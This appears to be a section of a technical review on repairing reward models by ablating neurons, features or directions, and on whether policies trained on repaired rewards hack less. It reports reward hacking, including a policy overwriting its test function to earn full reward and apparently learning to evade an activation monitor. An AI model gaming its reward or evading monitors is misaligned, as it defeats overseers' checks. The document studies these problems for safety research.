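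*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives an example of a specificity test on a policy. Ablating internal signals connected with exploiting a flawed code evaluator reduced the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points. When no evaluator was involved, coding accuracy hardly changed, falling from 61 to 59 percent. Ablating signals connected with successful coding instead lowered it to 44 percent, so the test could detect damage to coding ability. But the first ablation also increased ordinary failures, and the researchers don't present it as a clean repair.

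### How the repairs compare

The table sets the main studies against these standards. None of them tested a connection, so it has no column for that.

| Study | Parts changed | Compared with random parts? | Intervention | Widest test beyond the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinoda and colleagues (CIRM) | 1,900 or 21,500 neurons | No | Fixing at medians | General accuracy |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | A tenth of MLP neurons | Yes, but not matched by layer | Zeroing; copying between models | The opposite objective |
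| *SteerRM* | 10 SAE features | No | Zeroing, plus reconstruction | Pairs of equal style |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | 200 SAE features | Yes, in one of four models | Near-zeroing, plus reconstruction | New attack phrases; general accuracy |
| Fein and colleagues | One direction or several | Of little use here | Removal at the reward head | General accuracy |
| Liu, Bo and colleagues (HARVE) | Three or four directions | Of little use here | Removal and reversal at the reward head | Other kinds of flaw |

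Nearly all of these interventions remove something, so they test whether a part is necessary. No study in the table reports a test of sufficiency, which would keep the selected neurons or features and ablate the rest of the network. Tanwar and Atanasova came closest by copying activations from one reward model into another, but they studied helpfulness and harmlessness rather than a surface feature.

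Comparing with random parts makes sense for neurons and SAE features, but much less for directions at the reward head. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/64 with w_r, so removing it hardly changes any score. Almost any direction that affects the score would seem to have a large effect by comparison. A stricter test would compare the direction under study with random directions that have the same cosine with w_r.

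General accuracy is also a weak test of specificity, because it can stay the same when a bias moves from one feature to another. HARVE's tests on other kinds of flaw are a step towards a better measure of specificity.

### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have traced a connected circuit in a reward model. Nadaf describes work on the internal mechanisms of reward models as "almost non-existent" and the discovery of circuits across layers as "underdeveloped". His library reports a "circuit overlap" between different kinds of preference, but this only compares which ten sublayers have the largest shares of the score for each kind. It can't distinguish two circuits that connect the same ten sublayers differently.

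One obstacle is the need for matched inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that these are much harder to build for natural behaviour than for tasks with a fixed template.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025), whose title comes closest to claiming such a circuit, is a position paper that proposes a theory and a training method but reports no experiments. It suggests that reward models process rare kinds of input with separate circuits, which get little training and so make overconfident and inconsistent predictions. On this account, a policy in training would come to exploit the resulting errors in reward. The idea comes from Liu's earlier work on neurons that specialise in rare tokens in language models. Whether reward models have such circuits remains an open question.

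Liu writes the reward as a weighted sum of circuit activations plus a remainder:

r(x) = Σ_i w_i a_i(x) + ε(x).

Circuit i is specialised for rare inputs if

E_rare[|a_i(x)|] − E_common[|a_i(x)|] > τ,

where the two terms are its average activity on rare and common inputs and τ is a threshold. Nothing in this definition mentions connections. A single neuron that happens to be more active on legal questions would qualify, if legal questions were rare, whether or not it caused any mistakes.

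The paper then gives a bound on the error for rare inputs:

error_rare ≤ error_common + C √(k log(1/δ) / n) + β D.

Here k is the number of specialised circuits, n is the number of rare training examples, and D measures how differently the circuits for rare and common inputs behave. C and β are constants, and δ is conventionally the probability that such a bound fails. Going from 5 specialised circuits to 20 would double the middle term, and offsetting that would take four times as many rare examples. An upper bound only limits how large the error could be, so it doesn't support Liu's conclusion that the error grows with the number of specialised circuits. The actual error might stay the same or fall as circuits are added. The paper also gives no proof and doesn't define D precisely.

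In the proposed method, a researcher looks for neurons whose average activity differs between rare and common inputs, groups those that tend to be active together, and uses activation patching to check that they affect the reward. Neurons can be active together without being connected, so these groups still wouldn't qualify as circuits. The search could also miss neurons that meet Liu's definition, because it averages signed activations while the definition averages absolute ones. For example, a neuron that takes the values 1 and −1 equally often on rare inputs, and 0 on common ones, has a signed average of zero on both.

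Each circuit then gets a vulnerability score:

V = α(1 − consistency) + β · sensitivity + γ(1 − coverage).

Consistency is high if the circuit responds similarly to rare inputs with similar meanings. Sensitivity is how far a small change to the circuit can move the reward, and coverage is the share of rare inputs that activate the circuit. The researcher chooses the weights α, β and γ. According to the text, high consistency is a sign of exploitable uncertainty, but in the formula it lowers the vulnerability score. The formula fits the rest of the argument better.

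In the last stage, the developer retrains the reward model. Liu suggests generating examples that strongly activate the vulnerable circuits, giving rare examples more weight as training goes on, combining several reward models, and penalising the variance of each vulnerable circuit's activation across rare inputs. The penalty could easily backfire, because a circuit can minimise its variance by giving the same output for every rare input, and then it can't help separate good answers from bad ones. The generated examples also need target rewards, which preference data don't supply, because a comparison only records which of two responses somebody preferred.

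The theory also doesn't fit the best-documented biases very well, because long responses, hedging and bold text are common, and Fein and colleagues found strong biases on ordinary school mathematics. Poorly trained circuits for rare inputs more plausibly explain adversarial responses, which often look unlike anything in the training data. A researcher could test this by ablating the neurons that are more active on rare prompts and checking whether errors on those prompts fall more than they do after ablating equally active neurons from the same layers.

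### The Anchor-Adapter circuit lies in the policy

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, presented at ICML in 2026) claims to have found a circuit connected with spurious rewards, but that circuit is in the policy. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program usually checks the policy's final answer and no reward model is involved. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random, depended only on format, or went to wrong answers.

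Yan and colleagues argue that this training helped the model recall answers it had memorised. On MATH-500, a test the model had probably seen, training with rewards for wrong answers led the model to assign a higher probability to the correct answers but a lower probability to the full text of question and answer. On LiveMathBench, which was supposed to contain no questions the model had seen, both probabilities stayed low. In a Llama model that showed no sign of having memorised the questions, both probabilities fell.

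To find where the recall happens, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying MLP activations recovered much more than copying attention head activations. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They call layers 18 to 20 the "Functional Anchor", which triggers the recall, and the layers from 21 onwards "Structural Adapters", which transform the hidden state to make use of it.

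Recovery was already high in earlier layers, so this experiment locates the end of a window better than its start. The researchers chose layers 18 to 20 partly because another measure, of how much each layer's MLP weights affect the output, started to rise there. The comparison with Llama is also weaker than it looks, because copying activations can only recover an existing improvement, and a model with no memorised answers has little to recover, wherever its circuits are.

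The paper describes its method as path patching and claims that it identifies connections. But the experiment that locates the anchor swaps activations at whole layers, which shows that those layers carry useful information. The connection from anchor to adapters is an interpretation based on their order and on what changes in each. A path-patching test would copy only what layers 18 to 20 send to layer 21 and measure how much of the gain survived.

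*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, by Yan and colleagues, has better evidence of specificity than most of the reward-model studies. The team scaled selected MLP neurons up or down to strengthen or weaken the shortcut. According to the paper's lay summary, weakening the shortcut reduced the suspicious gains on questions the model had seen and left performance on new questions mostly unchanged.

This circuit explains what the policy learned from a bad reward. Even a perfect account of it wouldn't explain why a reward model favours long answers, because the random rewards didn't come from a network, so there was no reward model to ablate.

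### Why ablation can mislead

An ablation or a patch can push a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens with two coordinates whose ordinary values all lie within a circle of radius 1. Suppose one response has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the first response into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each coordinate's value is ordinary on its own.

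Now suppose a later neuron is active only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, and lowers the score by 4 points for each unit above that. Inside the circle, the sum never exceeds 1.41, so the neuron is always inactive. After the patch, the sum is 2 and the score falls by 2 points. This drop comes from a penalty that the reward model never applies to real responses, but a researcher would naturally attribute it to the coordinate that changed. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious".

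Other departures from the normal range are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including reconstruction by an SAE, moved hidden states away from their natural distribution. They stress that this shift doesn't by itself invalidate a result. That depends on what the researcher claims and on how the shift affects later layers, which is hard to determine without knowing the circuit.

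A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers do the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

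Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median percentage rose well above 100. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages.

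The order of the arithmetic also affected the results. Suppose a reward model gives two long answers bonuses of 4 points and 0.5 points, and a proposed circuit preserves 3 points and 1 point. Adding the bonuses first gives 4 out of 4.5, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each answer first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. Both procedures are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the 89 percent would think better of the circuit.

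The correct circuit sometimes depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were already known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the value to zero removes the positions and makes the connection look essential. Neither answer is wrong, so a researcher has to decide whether tracking position is part of the behaviour to explain.

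Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can at least be used to pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran four discovery methods on four language-model tasks and compared the resulting circuits on new prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on those prompts. It was usually only slightly worse, by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points.

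Zero ablation was often much less reliable than using replacement values from other prompts. Across the four methods, 41.2 percent of choices were wrong with zeros, compared with 18.0 percent with values from other prompts. The test on new prompts also used values from other prompts, which favors them in this comparison. Still, the result is a reason for caution about SteerRM and other studies that set features or neurons to zero.

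Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to the altered signals that a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. They took 100 wrong choices and restored some of the original signals outside the two circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the wrong choice and did so again on new prompts. The researchers selected only cases where the error was persistent and above a minimum size, so the 96 percent may not apply to wrong choices in general.

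The circuit for names is a clear example of ablation helping a circuit succeed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts that mention Mary more often. The circuit supposedly finds the repeated name and suppresses it, so it should fail when both names are repeated.

| Prompt | Full model's preference for the right name | Circuit's preference | Circuit divided by model |
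|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model did worse on the task as Mary's name appeared more often, but the circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation, which had removed the information that certain heads normally receive about the other names, leaving only the second "John". Those heads were then almost certain to suppress John. Someone who tested the circuit only on the original prompts would have seen a score of 0.895 and had no reason to suspect that the ablation had this effect.

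A proposed length circuit in a reward model could fail in a similar way. It might preserve the whole length bonus because the ablation disabled components that normally cancel the bonus for rambling answers. The circuit would pass the test on ordinary long answers but give rambling ones a bonus that the full model doesn't.

Quick estimates of activation patching can also disagree with the patching itself. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), activation patching ranked one head in the circuit for names seventh, but a gradient estimate of the same effect ranked it 27th.

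### The audit of ArmoRM's labelled heads

ArmoRM's 19 ratings may still be hard to interpret, even though they have names such as helpfulness and verbosity. An informal audit, which was not peer reviewed, tested whether each rating predicts which response people prefer. A rating passed if it scored the preferred response higher in at least 65 percent of pairs and the difference was statistically reliable. Only one rating passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on 799 pairs built from HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people had rated on five scales.

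On HH-RLHF, ArmoRM's verbosity rating favoured the preferred response in only 39 percent of pairs. The auditor then selected 200 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which people's ratings differed by at least 2 points for verbosity and at most 1 point on the other four scales. ArmoRM's verbosity rating identified the more verbose response in 95 percent of these pairs.

The auditor concludes that the failure on HH-RLHF came from the test, not the model. This is right for verbosity, though for a simpler reason than the audit suggests. A perfect measure of verbosity should fail to predict people's choices when they prefer the shorter response. The HH-RLHF test measured whether people preferred verbose responses, while the HelpSteer2 test measured whether ArmoRM could detect verbosity. Helpfulness is less clear. The accuracy of that rating rose from 42.9 percent on HH-RLHF to only 67.0 percent on pairs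 chosen to differ in helpfulness. The HH-RLHF sample also mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and in the latter people may well have preferred a refusal to a helpful answer.

Using separate heads also didn't make the ratings independent. The weight vectors of the 19 heads are nearly at right angles, but the ratings for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943 across 1,600 responses. All the heads take the same hidden state as input, and if helpful responses in the data also tend to be correct, both ratings will rise together. Deleting one head would therefore leave most of its information available through the others.

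Researchers' labels for neurons and SAE features need the same kind of check. For example, some of CIRM's "length" neurons might not respond at all to pairs that differ only in length and contain no refusals.

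## Does a policy trained on the repaired reward hack it less?

Few researchers have checked whether policies trained on a repaired reward hack it less. Most of the evidence comes from fixed pairs of responses, and some from best-of-N sampling and preference training. Only one experiment appears to have used online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the edited reward model to score. The results are mildly encouraging but far from showing that ablation prevents reward hacking.

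Fixed pairs are a weak test because optimisation can exploit errors that are too rare to show up in them. Suppose a repaired reward model no longer over-rewards long answers but still gives 3 extra points for an invented citation, which the starting policy produces in 1 response out of 1,000. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs would contain about two invented citations, too few for anyone to notice the error. In best-of-64 sampling, at least one candidate contains an invented citation for about 6 percent of prompts, and the reward model will usually pick it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an invented citation by exp(3/β), if the responses are otherwise equal. The share of responses with an invented citation rises to 29 percent at β = 0.5 and to 96 percent at β = 0.3.

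Liu, Bo and colleagues tested HARVE on fixed pairs and trained no policy on the edited scores, so its large gains don't show whether a policy trained on those scores would hack them less. A reward model's accuracy on fixed tests can be a poor predictor of how well it works in training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), generative reward models that reason before judging do better on validation tasks than those that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks during policy training and often reverses.

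*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites an earlier result that training stalls if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks the responses accurately. Edits that narrow the reward gaps, as removing the uncertainty direction did, could therefore stall training.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to √K, then fell. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If K is 3, the policy's responses are typically about e³, or 20, times as likely as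 they were under the starting policy.

Best-of-N sampling can move the distribution of responses away from the original policy's by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 nats for N = 64. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, so a reward model that works well under best-of-64 sampling may still fail when a policy is trained on it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a larger version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a policy can usefully drift, given the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

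σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset and an illustrative p of 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7. Drifting beyond K = 8.7 doesn't raise the ceiling, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Doubling the data raises the ceiling by less than 4 percent.

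This ceiling applies to any method of fitting or editing the proxy that uses only those comparisons. Contrastive pairs add some information, so an ablation based on them could in principle do better. But the theory treats each response's true reward as independent of the others, with no shared features such as length, so it can't be used to predict whether removing a length bonus would delay the decline.

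True quality also does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of responses correct, so best-of-N never makes the results worse. The harm from optimisation depends on whether the errors favour responses that it can find.

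*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on a reward that graded answers against lists of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell early in training, from 50 percent at step 15 to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained policy got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

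A repair may not last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the researchers periodically updated a proxy that gave a single score, using fresh judgments from a stronger model. Each update corrected the proxy, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. The researchers retrained the proxy rather than ablating parts of it, but an ablated reward model, which stays fixed during training, could well have the same problem.

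### Choosing among 64 responses

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit by having a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters write 64 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. For AlpacaEval, they built the length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, and tested it on 512 other prompts. For GSM8K, they fitted the edit on 512 questions and tested it on 807.

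The table gives the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, before and after the edit. The win rate is how often a language-model judge preferred the edited reward model's choice to the original's, statistically adjusted for length, so 50 percent means no difference.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
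|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the edited model's choices won more than half the time for four of the five reward models. The exception is AllenAI-Llama, whose win rate of 46.2 percent is significantly below 50. Its correlation with length was already small and hardly changed, so a change in length preference is unlikely to explain the loss. More likely, the direction also carried information about quality, because the longest and shortest of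 64 responses differ in much more than length, and the longest may often be more complete.

On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which chose the right answer on about 29 more questions. The other four reward models averaged 69.4 percent before and after the edit. Their scores had almost no correlation with length among these responses, so there was little length bias to remove.

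This is surprising, because the same four models had penalised long answers in the contrastive pairs. But the long answers in those pairs averaged 477 words, and a small model solving a school problem probably rarely writes that much. Contrastive pairs can therefore reveal a real bias that hardly affects the responses a policy normally produces.

Fein and colleagues also compared their edit with the length regression described earlier, which pools all prompts when it estimates the effect of length. Across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, the regression cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the average was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. A pooled correlation can arise because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores, which doesn't affect the choice between two answers to the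 same prompt. Best-of-N and any training method that compares responses to the same prompt depend only on comparisons within a prompt.

### Preference training on relabelled data

Shinoda and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on labels produced by CIRM, their method for silencing neurons. The training data were the roughly 60,000 pairs described earlier, each made up of the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest for a prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained policy's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the raw win rate, the win rate adjusted for length, and the average length in characters.

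| Policy and reward model | Correction | Adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | None | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 |
| | CIRM | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 |
| | Length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 |
| Llama, FsfairX | None | 37.78 | 49.74 | 2,368 |
| | CIRM | 39.49 | 51.19 | 2,345 |
| | Length penalty | 44.03 | 46.88 | 1,881 |
| Gemma, GRM | None | 58.77 | 57.24 | 1,779 |
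| | CIRM | 59.19 | 56.62 | 1,739 |
| | Length penalty | 61.52 | 50.04 | 1,400 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | None | 55.32 | 58.56 | 1,931 |
| | CIRM | 57.76 | 60.52 | 1,923 |
| | Length penalty | 60.96 | 54.56 | 1,611 |

CIRM raised the adjusted win rate in all four pairings and the raw win rate in three. In all four, the simple length penalty beat CIRM on the adjusted win rate but lowered the raw win rate, by up to 7 points. If we trust the judge and want both figures to improve, CIRM is the better choice. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the penalty made answers too short. With GRM's labels, the penalty made both policies write shorter answers than they did before DPO.

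It's much less clear that CIRM reduced reward hacking. Its largest gain, from 37.53 to 41.89 percent, came with no reduction in length. CIRM also didn't make FsfairX's labels any less biased, yet both policies trained on them improved, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from less biased labels.

Chance may account for some of the gains. With Llama and FsfairX, the researchers repeated the training while leaving out the neurons for one feature at a time. Leaving out the 100 neurons for exclamation marks, out of 1,900, lowered the adjusted win rate from 39.49 to 37.06 percent, below the 37.78 percent reached without CIRM. It would be odd if so few neurons mattered more than the whole intervention. A simpler explanation is that the win rate varies by a couple of points between training runs. If so, only the gain for Llama with GRM is clearly larger than that variation.

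The researchers also counted surface features in Gemma's answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. DPO with GRM's ordinary labels increased the average length from 1,323 to 1,538 characters and the number of bold markers from 14.8 to 21.2. With CIRM, the figures were 1,511 and 20.1, so it prevented about an eighth of the increase in length and a sixth of the increase in bold text. It prevented nearly all of the increase in paragraph breaks. With FsfairX, CIRM made almost no difference to any feature.

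The length penalty shortened GRM-trained Gemma's answers to 1,194 characters, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. This could be another case of a correction moving a bias from one feature to another, although a few answers with many exclamation marks could produce a difference that small.

DPO is also a mild test of hacking, because the training responses are fixed in advance. If the policy drifts towards a new way of earning undeserved reward, the reward model never scores the new responses, so it can't reinforce them.

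The DPO results confirm that a reward model with higher benchmark accuracy does not always produce a better policy. INF, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, was the most accurate on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. But Llama trained on INF's labels had an adjusted win rate of 40.63 percent, slightly lower than when it was trained on labels from the much smaller GRM with CIRM.

### Reinforcement learning against an edited reward model

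*BiasReducer* (September 2026) may be the only published test of online reinforcement learning against an ablated reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the reward head of RM-Mistral, which HARVE had also edited. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimated the direction in which the hidden state varies with a learned signal for that attribute across ordinary responses, then reduced the head's weight along that direction. They chose the strongest edit that kept the accuracy loss on validation pairs within a fixed limit.

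This direction probably includes both the attribute and whatever tends to accompany it. In a version that edits one attribute at a time, using this broader direction raised scores on RM-Bench's Hard split by an average of 6.2 points, while using the direction from the sparse autoencoder's decoder raised them by only 0.5. The training runs therefore tested a fairly broad edit rather than the removal of a single feature.

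They trained two small policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO usually divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores, so shrinking all the reward gaps by the same factor shouldn't slow learning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the trained policies for quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, and for verbosity and sycophancy.

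| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

When trained on the original reward, Qwen came close to textbook reward hacking. Its answers grew by 57 words and became much more verbose, but their quality barely improved. With the edited reward, they grew by only 11 words and improved more. Llama's answers reached the same quality with both rewards, but were shorter and less sycophantic with the edited one. The edited reward can't have worked just by making the policies learn less, because quality rose at least about as much as with the original.

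This is the best evidence so far that editing a reward model can reduce hacking in training, but it comes from one reward model and two small policies. RM-Mistral also had the lowest accuracy of the five reward models on both style tests in the paper, so it had more bias to remove than most. On one of those tests, where people had always preferred the shorter response, the edit raised its accuracy from 20.3 to 56.1 percent. The resulting gain in judged quality was about a quarter of a point for Qwen and zero for Llama, so a large improvement on fixed pairs may lead to little improvement in training.

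The ratings also cover only some of the ways a policy could replace one bias with another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their policy became more confident and less accurate. The table would show a similar shift here only if Claude detected the errors and lowered its quality ratings.

### Intervening in the policy's training

An alternative to repairing the reward is to monitor the policy for hacking. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the policy earn full reward by overwriting the function that tested its code. After ordinary training, it did so on about 79 percent of the evaluation problems. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the policy's internal activations to detect this cheating, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of any response it flagged. The policy did not learn to cheat in any of the three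 runs with this penalty, although the classifier was only about 80 percent accurate.

Discarding the flagged responses was less reliable than penalising them, and the policy learned to cheat in one of three runs. Across the monitors tested, accuracy fell by about 16 points during the runs that ended in cheating, perhaps because the policy had learned to evade detection. An ablated reward model could fail in the same way if the policy finds responses that the repair doesn't cover.

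Detecting this loophole is much easier than detecting spurious reward, because the researchers knew exactly what cheating looked like and could label examples of it, whereas nobody can say exactly when an answer has become too long. Their results still suggest that one run is not enough to test a repair. Most runs either avoided cheating entirely or ended up cheating on 40 to 60 percent of problems, so a single run could have made almost any method look like a success or a failure.

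### The experiment that would answer the question

A convincing test would start by planting a bias, so that the researchers know the reward for it is spurious. They could have a gold reward model label the training pairs, then add a harmless closing sentence, such as "I hope this clears things up", to one response in some of the pairs. The sentence would go on the preferred response in 80 percent of those pairs and on the other response in the rest. A reward model trained on this data should learn to give the sentence a bonus of about log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points.

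Next, they would locate the parts responsible and ablate them. Suppose the ablation removes three quarters of the bonus, and the starting policy uses the sentence in 1 percent of its responses. If the responses are otherwise equal, the optimal policy uses it this often:

| Penalty on drift (β) | Full bonus | A quarter of the bonus left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 4% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% | 24% |

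The repair looks successful with β at 0.5 or 0.25, but with β at 0.1, about a quarter of the responses contain the sentence. The researchers would therefore have to test several values of β before concluding that the repair works.

To test this, researchers would train policies on at least four rewards: the original, the repaired one, one with random parts ablated instead, and one from a reward model trained on the same labels without the planted sentence. The last shows what a perfect repair could achieve. The random parts should match those ablated in the repair in layer and activity or, for directions, in cosine with w_r. If the policy trained with random parts ablated uses the planted sentence as rarely as the one trained on the repaired reward, the benefit came from disturbing the reward model rather than from removing the right part.

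The gold model and human judges should then rate the answers with the planted sentence deleted, so that it can't affect their ratings. Adding a different language model as a judge would help catch errors in the gold model, which the policy could also learn to exploit.

Researchers also have to compare the policies at the same distance from the starting policy. Suppose that after 500 steps, the policy trained on the original reward has a KL divergence of 20 and uses the sentence in 60 percent of its answers, while the policy trained on the ablated reward has a divergence of 8 and uses it in 15 percent. If the first policy also used the sentence in 15 percent of its answers when its divergence was 8, the ablation only slowed training. Researchers should measure KL divergence over whole responses, because a small value per token can add up to a large one over several hundred tokens.

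Finally, they could plant a second sentence with its own bonus and leave that bonus in place. If the policy trained on the ablated reward uses the second sentence more than the policy trained on the original reward at the same distance, the repair has redirected the hacking rather than reduced it. Each condition would need several runs with different random seeds, but the models could be small, since Liu, Miao and colleagues found measurable hacking in policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters.
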